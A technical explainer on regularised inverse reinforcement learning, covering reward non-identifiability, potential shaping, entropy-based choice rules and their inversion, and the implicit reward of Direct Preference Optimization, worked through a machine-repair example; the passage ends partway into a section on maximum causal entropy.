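# Regularised inverse reinforcement learning and its assumptions

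## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to infer, and why is the answer not unique?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer watches a person, an animal or a machine make choices, assumes that the choices serve some goal, and looks for a reward function (a numerical score for each action in each situation) that would explain them. This reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The regularised version assumes that the agent maximises reward minus a convex penalty on its choice probabilities. This assumption responds to two defects of the original problem. Many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, and exact maximisation doesn't account for the variation in real behaviour.

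### A machine that wears out

Most work in the field describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

In this example, an operator decides each day whether to run or repair a machine, which is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 7 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns nothing and leaves it worn. A repair costs 3, and the machine is good the next day. The discount factor is ½, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short.

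A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the operator can expect from state $s$ onwards, and its Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the operator takes action $a$ today and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

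In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value. Here it runs a good machine, which has value 10, and repairs a worn one, which has value 2. These values are consistent, since 7 + ½(½·10 + ½·2) = 10 and −3 + ½·10 = 2.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 7 | good or worn, ½ each | 10 |
| good | repair | −3 | good | 2 |
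| worn | run | 0 | worn | 1 |
| worn | repair | −3 | good | 2 |

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. For an operator who starts with a good machine and acts optimally, it puts weight 0.8 on running a good machine and 0.2 on repairing a worn one. Weighting the rewards by these frequencies and summing gives 0.8·7 − 0.2·3 = 5, and dividing by 1 − γ recovers the value of 10. For a fixed occupancy measure, total reward is a linear function of $r$.

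### The inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the reward that a demonstrator (many papers say "expert") maximises. The observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and sees either the demonstrator's whole policy or only some trajectories. The demonstrator is assumed to act optimally. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) proposed the task, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms.

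A table of what the operator does in each state is enough to reproduce the operator's behaviour, but the reward becomes useful when circumstances change. If repairs started to fail half the time, the true reward would favour leaving a worn machine alone, because a repair costs 3 and brings an expected later gain of only about 2.3. Someone who had copied the old policy would keep repairing worn machines. In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Arora and Doshi (2021) relate Russell's general argument that even a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy useless while the reward remains as valid as before.

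Researchers also use inverse reinforcement learning because rewards are hard to write by hand. In Arora and Doshi's example, a designer who rewards a car merging onto a motorway for matching the speed of the traffic has still left out its distance from the cars ahead and behind. Some researchers want the reward itself, as an account of what an animal or a person wants; AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the study of animal behaviour among the uses. The method can also work at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps system that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

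What can the observer conclude from an optimal policy? For rewards that depend on the state alone, Ng and Russell proved that a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0 .$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$ is the list of state values under $\pi$, so the condition requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. The operator's reward depends on the action too, and the same reasoning then yields two conditions:

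$$r(\text{good, repair}) \le 0.8\,r(\text{good, run}) + 0.2\,r(\text{worn, repair}),$$
$$r(\text{worn, run}) \le 0.4\,r(\text{good, run}) + 0.6\,r(\text{worn, repair}).$$

That is all the information there is: four unknown numbers and two inequalities, with no equation among them.

Choosing what the reward may depend on is already a substantive assumption. If it could depend only on the machine's condition, repairs would be free, and an operator who preferred good machines would repair every day. Only a constant reward would be consistent with the observed policy. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classifies such cases geometrically, separating problems where some reward makes the observed policy strictly best from problems where the policy can at most tie with others.

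### Which rewards fit

A constant reward always fits. If the same number goes in all four places, both inequalities hold with equality. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. More data of the same kind do not help, because the all-zero reward stays consistent with the evidence after any number of demonstrations in any number of environments, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

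Multiplying a reward by a positive number also changes nothing, because it multiplies all Q-values alike. Amin and Singh regard this as a matter of units, like counting in dollars or in cents, and that seems right as long as there is no regulariser. (With one, the size of the reward relative to the penalty affects how random the behaviour is.)

The slack in the inequalities causes more ambiguity. Suppose the observer knows that running earns a reward of 7 on a good machine and 0 on a worn one, and that a repair has the same reward in both states. The observer can infer from the policy only that the reward for a repair is between about −4.67 and 7, so the operator could dislike repairs, be indifferent to them or enjoy them. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity "experimental" because watching the same demonstrator in other environments can reduce it.

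Potential shaping is the least obvious source of ambiguity. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that the optimal policy stays the same. The proof takes one line. Along any trajectory the added terms sum to

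$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because the positive part of each term cancels the negative part of the next. As $T$ grows the factor $\gamma^T$ drives the first piece on the right to zero. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the starting state does not depend on anything the demonstrator does. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays put, whatever the transition probabilities are.

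Let Φ be 8 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one. Averaged over next states, the four rewards in the table become 1, −7, 0 and 1. The reward for repairing a worn machine rises from −3 to 1, the same as for running a good one. The gaps between the Q-values are still 8 in the good state and 1 in the worn state, so the operator behaves identically. An observer who inferred these rewards would conclude that the operator likes repairing worn machines, and no amount of further observation of this machine would correct the mistake.

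Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment only if the added term is computed from the state that the machine actually reaches. In the rewards 1, −7, 0 and 1, that term is averaged over the old transition probabilities. If half of all repairs now fail, repairing is still optimal under these rewards, but no longer under the true reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other additive change to the reward will alter the optimal policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened this by showing that even when certain transitions are known to be impossible, potential shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, provided that the agent can steer between the possible transitions.

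For a single known environment the ambiguity is much wider, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterised it exactly in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let Ψ be any function of the state. Suppose a new reward gives each optimal action the expected reward $\Psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')]$, and gives every other action less than the same formula gives for that action. The new reward then has Ψ as its value function and the same optimal actions as the old one, and every reward with those optimal actions has this form. So an observer who knows an optimal policy perfectly learns which actions are best in each state, but nothing about how much better they are. Even this result depends on a favourable assumption, that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. Only this assumption rules out constant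 rewards, because under them the operator would occasionally repair a good machine.

### Demonstrators who vary

Besides leaving the reward ambiguous, the assumption of exact optimality often fails to fit the data. Rawat and Rust note that in a Markov decision process a single action generically attains the highest Q-value in each state. The optimal policy is then deterministic, but the policies researchers estimate from real behaviour are mostly mixed.

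Suppose the operator repairs a worn machine nine days out of ten. Under the rewards in the table, an optimal operator repairs it every time, so the record has probability zero. The same is true of every other reward that makes one of the two actions strictly better. The remaining candidates make running and repairing a worn machine exactly equally good, so they are as compatible with one repair in ten as with nine. Now suppose that, in a record of thousands of days, the operator also repairs a good machine once by mistake. Both inequalities must then hold as equations, and the only rewards that satisfy them are degenerate ones, shaped versions of zero under which every policy is optimal.

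Econometricians explain choices that look random by supposing that the chooser follows a deterministic rule but sees things the observer does not. A policy regulariser instead makes the optimal policy itself random, and also unique. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses that uniqueness to exclude constant rewards.

### Early remedies

The first algorithms kept the assumption of exact optimality and added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that maximises, summed over states, the gap between the Q-value of the demonstrated action and that of the best alternative, with a bound on the size of the rewards. This is a linear program in $r$, so a computer can solve it quickly. The maximum-margin method excludes constant rewards, for which the gap is zero.

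This rule need not recover the demonstrator's reward. If rewards are assigned to state-action pairs and bounded between −1 and 1, it gives +1 to each action in the operator's policy and −1 to every other action. These rewards only restate the policy as numbers and leave out the cost of a repair. The rule is a convention for breaking ties, and nothing in the operator's behaviour supports it over another convention. Versions of it are still in use. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024) maximises the expected reward gap between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. With the same bounds, this gives the same rewards for the operator's machine.

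Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich extended the idea in 2006 with maximum margin planning, which requires the demonstration to earn more reward than each alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two. The method struggles when no single policy is clearly better than the rest, which is often the case with noisy demonstrations.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to match the demonstrator's performance rather than recover the reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = w \cdot \phi$. A policy's total reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the discounted totals of the features. In the operator example, let the features be productive runs and repairs, with true weights 7 and −3. The optimal policy accumulates 1.6 discounted runs and 0.4 discounted repairs, so its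 total reward is again 1.6·7 − 0.4·3 = 10. Any policy with the same two totals also earns 10, and would still match the operator's reward if the weights were 20 and −1. If the totals are only close, the loss in total reward is at most the length of $w$ times the distance between the two lists. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the demonstrator without knowing the weights, which Abbeel and Ng acknowledge their algorithm may never recover.

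Different policies can also produce the same totals. An operator who tosses a fair coin whenever the machine is worn accumulates, on average, 1.5 productive runs and 0.25 repairs. Another operator makes a single random choice on the first day, either to repair the machine whenever it is worn (with probability 5/8) or never to repair it (with probability 3/8), and has the same average totals. Feature matching cannot choose between these policies, though anyone who watched for a week would probably see the difference.

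Control theorists and economists worked on this problem before machine learning researchers did. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which linear control laws are optimal for some quadratic cost. Engineers still call the problem inverse optimal control, and the lecture notes *An Invitation to Imitation* prefer that name for the machine-learning versions too. In the 1980s economists began to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. A well-known early example, Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaced its engines, has much the same structure as the machine above. Russell's abstract followed in 1998.

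## How does a policy regulariser let a reward be read off behaviour?

If an agent maximises exactly, its choices don't show how much better one action is than another. A policy regulariser makes each action's probability change smoothly with its advantage over the others, so an observer can work back from the probabilities to the advantages.

### The regularised decision problem

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, set out the general framework. They keep the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process, and change only what the agent maximises:

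$$J_\Omega(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big( r(s_t,a_t) - \Omega(\pi(\cdot|s_t)) \big)\right].$$

The policy regulariser Ω is a strictly convex function of the action probabilities, and it is subtracted from the agent's reward in every state the agent visits. The most common choice is negative Shannon entropy, $\Omega(p) = \lambda \sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, where the temperature λ scales the penalty. This penalty is zero when the agent takes one action for certain and falls to $-\lambda \log n$ when it chooses evenly among $n$ actions, so in effect it is a bonus for variety. Another choice is negative Tsallis entropy, which comes from a family of measures of spread with parameters $q$ and $k$. With $q = 2$ and $k = 1$, it is $\Omega(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2 - 1$.

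Take a single state first, and suppose that the Q-values there are fixed numbers $q(a)$. The agent picks the probabilities that maximise its average Q-value minus the penalty. The highest total it can reach depends on $q$, and mathematicians call this function the convex conjugate of Ω:

$$\Omega^*(q) = \max_p \left\{ \sum_a p(a)\,q(a) - \Omega(p) \right\}.$$

Strict convexity means that the penalty at the average of two different lists of probabilities is lower than the average of their two penalties. If two lists tied for the best total, their average would have the average of their expected Q-values but less than the average of their penalties, so its total would be higher than theirs. The agent therefore has exactly one best list.

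The gradient of Ω* gives that list. Raising one action's Q-value by a small amount raises the best total by that amount times the probability of the action, so the slope of Ω* in the direction of an action is the probability with which the agent takes it. For negative Shannon entropy the two functions are

$$\Omega^*(q) = \lambda \log \sum_a e^{q(a)/\lambda}, \qquad \nabla\Omega^*(q)(a) = \frac{e^{q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{q(b)/\lambda}}.$$

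The left-hand one is a smooth version of the maximum, and the right-hand one is the softmax choice rule, which economists call multinomial logit.

When there are many states, the Q-values depend on what the agent will do and pay later. Geist and colleagues replace the maximum in the usual optimality equation by Ω*:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot)), \qquad \pi(\cdot|s) = \nabla\Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot)).$$

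These Q-values are "soft" because the future values in them include the regulariser. The equations for $Q$ and $V$ are circular, but they can be solved by starting from any guess for $V$, computing $Q$, applying Ω* to get a new $V$, and repeating. Geist and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so there is only one solution for $V$, which determines a single $Q$ and a single policy.

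Solving the operator's machine example with negative Shannon entropy at λ = 1 gives a value of 10.14 for the good state and 2.42 for the worn state.

| State | Action | Reward | Soft Q-value | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 7 | 10.14 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |
| good | repair | −3 | 2.07 | 0.0003 | −8.07 |
| worn | run | 0 | 1.21 | 0.298 | −1.21 |
| worn | repair | −3 | 2.07 | 0.702 | −0.35 |

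The operator now repairs a worn machine on seven days out of ten, and repairs a good one by mistake about three times in ten thousand. Lowering the temperature brings the behaviour closer to optimal, and at λ ≈ 0.45 the operator repairs a worn machine on nine days out of ten.

With the Tsallis regulariser, the operator instead repairs a worn machine 74 percent of the time. The operator never repairs a good one, because this regulariser gives zero probability to actions whose value is far enough below the best action's.

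Variety reduces the reward the operator collects. Starting with a good machine, the policy in the table collects 9.86 in plain reward, compared with 10 for the exact optimum. Geist and colleagues bound this loss by the range of Ω divided by 1 − γ, which here is log 2 / ½, or about 1.39.

Two other devices in this literature are also called regularisation. An analyst fitting a reward may penalise large or complicated reward functions, or may start from a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over rewards held before seeing the data. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list both among the heuristics for picking one reward out of the many that fit, and point out that none is guaranteed to find the true one. Unlike these penalties and priors, which are part of the analyst's method, Ω is part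 of the model of the demonstrator. It is a claim about how a reward turns into behaviour, and collecting more data does not make that claim matter less.

### Inverting the choice rule

Jeon and colleagues state the inverse problem as follows, writing $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy:

$$\arg\max_{r} \left\{ J_\Omega(r,\pi_E) - \max_{\pi} J_\Omega(r,\pi) \right\}.$$

The quantity in braces is what the demonstrator achieves under a candidate reward minus the best that anyone could achieve. It is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal for the candidate. A constant reward no longer fits every demonstrator. When the regulariser is negative Shannon entropy, the only optimal policy for a constant reward is to choose uniformly at random, so the reward fits only a demonstrator who does that.

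With Shannon entropy the inversion is short. Taking logarithms in the softmax rule gives $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and writing out $Q$ gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

This equation holds for every action in every state. Without a regulariser, $V(s) = Q(s,a)$ holds only for the best actions, and the others satisfy an inequality. This is why the operator's exactly optimal policy gave two inequalities and no equation.

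For the machine, inserting the two state values recovers the true rewards. The reward for repairing a worn machine, for example, is −0.35 + 2.42 − ½·10.14 = −3. But the observer sees only the probabilities, not $V$. Rolland and colleagues restate a theorem of Cao and co-authors that identifies the rewards consistent with a policy. If the policy gives every action positive probability, any function $v$ of the state can stand in for $V$, and for each $v$ exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with $v$ as its value function. Changing $v$ is potential shaping. So the operator's policy determines the four rewards up to two free numbers, one for each state.

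Other regularisers need a more general argument. Geist and colleagues had already given a recipe. Find any numbers $\hat q(s,a)$ for which the demonstrator's policy is the regularised best response, $\pi_E(\cdot|s) = \nabla\Omega^*(\hat q(s,\cdot))$, treat them as Q-values, and subtract the discounted value of the next state:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\Omega^*(\hat q(s',\cdot)).$$

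The recipe needs the transition probabilities and a formula for $\nabla\Omega^*$ that one can invert, and such a formula is available for few regularisers beyond Shannon entropy. Jeon and colleagues saw both requirements as obstacles, and their solution removes them.

The gradient of Ω at the demonstrator's policy supplies the numbers $\hat q$. To see why, define the Bregman divergence between two lists of probabilities,

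$$D_\Omega(p\,\|\,p') = \Omega(p) - \Omega(p') - \langle \nabla\Omega(p'),\, p - p' \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying entry by entry and summing. It is the height of Ω at $p$ above the tangent drawn at $p'$. Since Ω is strictly convex, this height is positive unless the two lists are equal. Now set $\hat q(s,\cdot) = \nabla\Omega(\pi_E(\cdot|s))$ and ask which $p$ maximises $\langle p, \hat q\rangle - \Omega(p)$. Apart from terms that do not contain $p$, this expression is $-D_\Omega(p\,\|\,\pi_E)$, so the maximiser is $\pi_E$ itself. Nobody has to know Ω* to carry out this step.

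Potential shaping then removes the transition probabilities. Take $\Phi(s) = \Omega^*(\hat q(s,\cdot))$ as the potential and add $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$ to $\hat r$. The next-state terms cancel, which leaves $\hat q(s,a) - \Omega^*(\hat q(s,\cdot))$. The value of Ω* at this point is easy to find because its maximiser is already known to be $\pi_E$: it equals $\langle \pi_E, \hat q\rangle - \Omega(\pi_E)$. Writing $\Omega'(s,a)$ for the entry of $\nabla\Omega(\pi_E(\cdot|s))$ that belongs to action $a$, the result is

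$$t(s,a) = \Omega'(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_E}\left[\Omega'(s,a')\right] + \Omega(\pi_E(\cdot|s)).$$

Computing this reward requires only the demonstrator's action probabilities in state $s$, the regulariser and its gradient, without a discount factor, a model of the environment or a search for an optimal policy. Any shaped version of $t$ is also a solution.

### Four actions, two rewards

Jeon and colleagues test the formula on a problem with one state and four actions, which the demonstrator takes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. When Ω is negative Shannon entropy and λ = 1, the gradient is $\log p(a) + 1$, and its average under the policy is $\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) + 1$. Subtracting this average from the gradient and adding Ω leaves only $\log p(a)$.

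For the Tsallis regulariser with $q = 2$ and $k = 1$, the gradient is $2p(a)$. Its average under the policy is twice the sum of the squared probabilities, 2·0.30 = 0.6, and Ω is 0.30 − 1 = −0.7. Subtracting the average from the gradient and adding Ω gives a reward of $2p(a) - 1.3$.

| Probability of the action | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, Shannon (λ = 1) | −2.30 | −1.61 | −1.20 | −0.92 |
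| Reward, Tsallis (q = 2, k = 1) | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

The rewards in both rows explain the same behaviour perfectly, each under its own regulariser, and rank the actions in the same order. Their spacing differs because reward differences depend on the ratios between probabilities under Shannon entropy, but on the differences between them under this Tsallis regulariser. Doubling a probability from 0.1 to 0.2, or from 0.2 to 0.4, adds 0.69 to the Shannon reward. The same two steps add 0.2 and 0.4 to the Tsallis reward.

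The spacing matters when someone uses the reward for a trade-off. Suppose a new option is a coin toss between the first and fourth actions. Under Shannon, its average reward is −1.61, the same as the second action's. Under Tsallis, its average is −0.8, which is better than the second action's −0.9. We cannot tell from the frequencies alone which comparison is right, because the difference comes entirely from the assumed regulariser.

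The temperature, λ, is another assumption that an observer cannot check from behaviour in one environment. At λ = 2 the Shannon rewards all double, to −4.61, −3.22, −2.41 and −1.83, and the predicted behaviour is unchanged. Geist and colleagues note that scaling the regulariser is equivalent to scaling the reward. An observer who does not know λ can therefore learn the reward only in units of λ.

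### Suboptimality as a divergence

Jeon and colleagues prove that $t$ is a solution by showing what an agent does when it maximises this reward. In any one state, an agent with policy π collects on average

$$\langle \pi, t\rangle - \Omega(\pi) = \langle \nabla\Omega(\pi_E),\, \pi - \pi_E\rangle + \Omega(\pi_E) - \Omega(\pi) = -D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E).$$

Summing over time gives

$$J_\Omega(t,\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t'=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t'} D_\Omega\big(\pi(\cdot|s_{t'})\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot|s_{t'})\big)\right].$$

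The agent receives only penalties for departing from the demonstrator's probabilities, so its best total is zero, which it reaches by copying the demonstrator. Regularised control with this reward is therefore imitation, and the regulariser determines the divergence that measures the agent's errors. For Shannon entropy, the divergence is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a)\log(\pi(a)/\pi_E(a))$. For the Tsallis regulariser above, it is the sum of squared differences between the agent's and the demonstrator's probabilities. An agent that chose uniformly among the four actions would receive a penalty of 0.12 with the Shannon regulariser and 0.05 with the Tsallis regulariser.

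The link between lost reward and divergence does not depend on this special reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for any reward $r$ with regularised optimal policy π*, the amount by which another policy falls short is a Bregman divergence between the two. They state the result for occupancy measures, and written out state by state it becomes

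$$J_\Omega(r,\pi^*) - J_\Omega(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} D_\Omega\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right].$$

They assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, and that the regulariser is steep, meaning that its gradient grows without bound as the probability of an action approaches zero. Negative Shannon entropy is steep, but the Tsallis regulariser with $q = 2$ is not, so an optimal policy under it can give some actions zero probability.

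Steepness keeps every optimal probability above zero. At such an optimum, the agent cannot gain by shifting a little probability from any action to any other, so the soft Q-values must equal $\nabla\Omega(\pi^*)$ plus a constant shared by all actions in the state. Substituting this into the payoff from a single deviation shows that the loss in that state is $D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The state values then cancel along the trajectory, as in the proof of potential shaping, leaving the discounted sum of the losses.

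We can check the equation numerically with the machine example. Suppose the machine is equally likely to start good or worn, and λ = 1 with Shannon entropy. The regularised optimum is then worth 6.28. A policy that always runs a good machine and always repairs a worn one has no entropy and earns 6, which is 0.28 less than the optimum. For the other side of the equation, the machine is worn for 0.8 discounted days under this policy, and the policy's divergence from the optimal one on each of those days is −log 0.702 = 0.35. Multiplying the two gives 0.28, and the days with a good machine add almost nothing.

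It follows that the demonstrator's shortfall under a candidate reward is the divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and those the reward predicts, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. An observer minimises this shortfall by choosing the reward whose predictions best match the observed probabilities. With Shannon entropy, this is the same as maximising the discounted log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices.

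The reason the regulariser removes so much ambiguity is geometric. For a fixed reward, total reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat faces and corners. Total reward therefore peaks at a corner, or along a whole face if there is a tie. Changing the reward slightly usually leaves the peak at the same corner, so a wide range of rewards leads to the same policy. Subtracting a steep convex penalty moves the peak into the interior, where the slope of the reward must match the slope of the penalty in every direction the occupancy measure can move. Jeon and colleagues show that $t$ is the slope of the penalty, that is, the gradient of the average penalty with respect to the occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the directions in which the reward can still vary as those perpendicular to the set of occupancy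 measures, and these are the potential-shaping directions.

### Why log π always fits

With Shannon entropy at λ = 1, the recovered reward is the logarithm of the observed policy. A reward of this form perfectly fits any policy that gives every action positive probability. It would fit an operator who mostly repairs good machines and leaves worn ones unrepaired just as well as it fits a sensible one. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator is pursuing a goal or that the assumption of regularised optimality holds. Geist and colleagues give log π as an example of why their solution is "not very practical".

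In the machine example, taking log π as the reward gives approximately 0 for running a good machine and −8.07 for repairing it, and −1.21 for running a worn machine and −0.35 for repairing it (last column of the first table in this section). Repairing a worn machine looks better than running it, and the cost of 3 no longer appears. These rewards already include the long-run benefit of having a good machine tomorrow, whereas the true reward excludes that benefit and the transition probabilities account for it.

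The mistake matters when the environment changes. Suppose again that half of all repairs begin to fail. At the same temperature, an operator with the true reward would cut repairs of a worn machine from 70 to 31 percent of days, but an agent that optimises log π would still repair it on 70 percent. Under this reward, the value of each state is the logarithm of the sum of the old probabilities, which is log 1 = 0 whatever the transitions are. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one state to another, and it repeats the old policy. With any other regulariser, an agent that optimises $t$ also repeats the old policy, because the proof that $t$ leads to imitation does not use the transition probabilities.

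So the inversion formula alone gives the observer no more information than a table of the demonstrator's choices. Since $t$ is one member of a family of shaped rewards, the observer needs information from outside the policy to choose among them. One possible source is a restriction on the reward, for example that it depends on a few named features. Another is a second demonstrator with the same reward in a different environment.

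### Departures from a reference policy

Shannon entropy treats uniform choice as the behaviour that costs least. Often a more natural baseline is some existing policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as a habit or the behaviour of a system before training. Geist and colleagues show that a Bregman divergence to a given policy can itself serve as the regulariser. The usual example is the Kullback-Leibler penalty, $\Omega(p) = \lambda \sum_a p(a)\log\big(p(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\big)$. The optimal policy then reweights the reference,

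$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

and the inversion formula gives

$$t(s,a) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_E(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)},$$

again up to potential shaping. An action earns a positive reward if the demonstrator takes it more often than the reference policy does, and a demonstrator who behaves exactly like the reference gets a reward of zero everywhere.

With this regulariser, the most frequent action need not have the highest reward. If the demonstrator's four probabilities are again 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the reference policy's are 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.6, and λ = 1, then the rewards are 0.69, 0.69, 0.18 and −0.41. The demonstrator takes the fourth action most often, but that action has the lowest reward because it is the only one taken less often than under the reference policy. If the reference policy were uniform, the rewards would be the Shannon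 rewards plus a constant, and the fourth action would have the highest reward. An observer using this regulariser therefore has to know the reference policy as well as the demonstrator's choices.

### Implicit rewards in language models

In the training of language models the reference policy is known, because it is the model before the last stage of training. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward function to people's comparisons of pairs of responses. It then trains the model to maximise that reward minus a Kullback-Leibler penalty for departing from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the inversion formula to merge the two steps. The prompt $x$ plays the part of the state and the whole response $y$ that of the action. There is no later state, so

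$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \lambda \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over all possible responses and far too large to compute. (They write β for λ.) They assume that people compare responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the logistic function of $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. The unknown term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The training procedure then adjusts the model's own probabilities until the differences in log-ratio match the comparisons, and it never fits a separate reward function.

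This reverses the order of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer is given a policy and computes a reward from it. Here the information about the reward comes from the comparisons, and training produces the policy. Because the engineer chooses the regulariser, nobody has to guess how the model trades reward against departures from the reference. The method still makes an assumption about human behaviour, but it is now the Bradley–Terry model of the people who make the comparisons.

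The trained model's log-ratio is its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that under mild assumptions every class of equivalent rewards contains one in log-ratio form. The freedom to add a function of the prompt is the one-step counterpart of the freedom to choose $v$. The implicit reward can therefore be used to compare responses to the same prompt, but a difference in implicit reward between responses to different prompts has no meaning by itself.

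The scale again depends on the temperature. If people prefer one response to another nine times out of ten, the reward difference is log 9, or about 2.2. To match this preference exactly, a model has to raise the odds of the better response against the worse one, relative to the reference model, by a factor of 9 at λ = 1 and by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, at λ = 0.1.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the same rearrangement as a way to recover the reward from the optimal policy. The policy has to be optimal for this to work. Anyone with both models can compute the log-ratio at any stage of training, and it always gives a reward for which the current model would be optimal. But if training has stopped short of the optimum, or the comparisons covered few responses of the relevant kind, that reward may differ from the one behind the people's preferences, and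 the difference can't be detected from the log-ratio alone.

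## What do noisy choice models assume about the demonstrator?

The softmax choice rule fits an operator who repairs a worn machine on seven days out of ten, but it doesn't explain why the operator skips the repair on the other three. An observer may use the rule as a cautious guess about someone whose behaviour is only partly known. Alternatively, the operator may respond to payoffs that the observer can't see, make mistakes, or need effort to work out which action is best. These interpretations all lead to nearly the same formula, but they can imply different Q-values, rewards and conclusions about what the operator gains.

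### The least committed guess

The principle of maximum entropy, due to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the evidence. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) apply it to behaviour in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Their evidence is the demonstrator's feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng also matched. Among all policies with those totals, they choose the one whose actions are hardest to predict.

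They measure unpredictability by causal entropy. In the discounted form given by Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\right].$$

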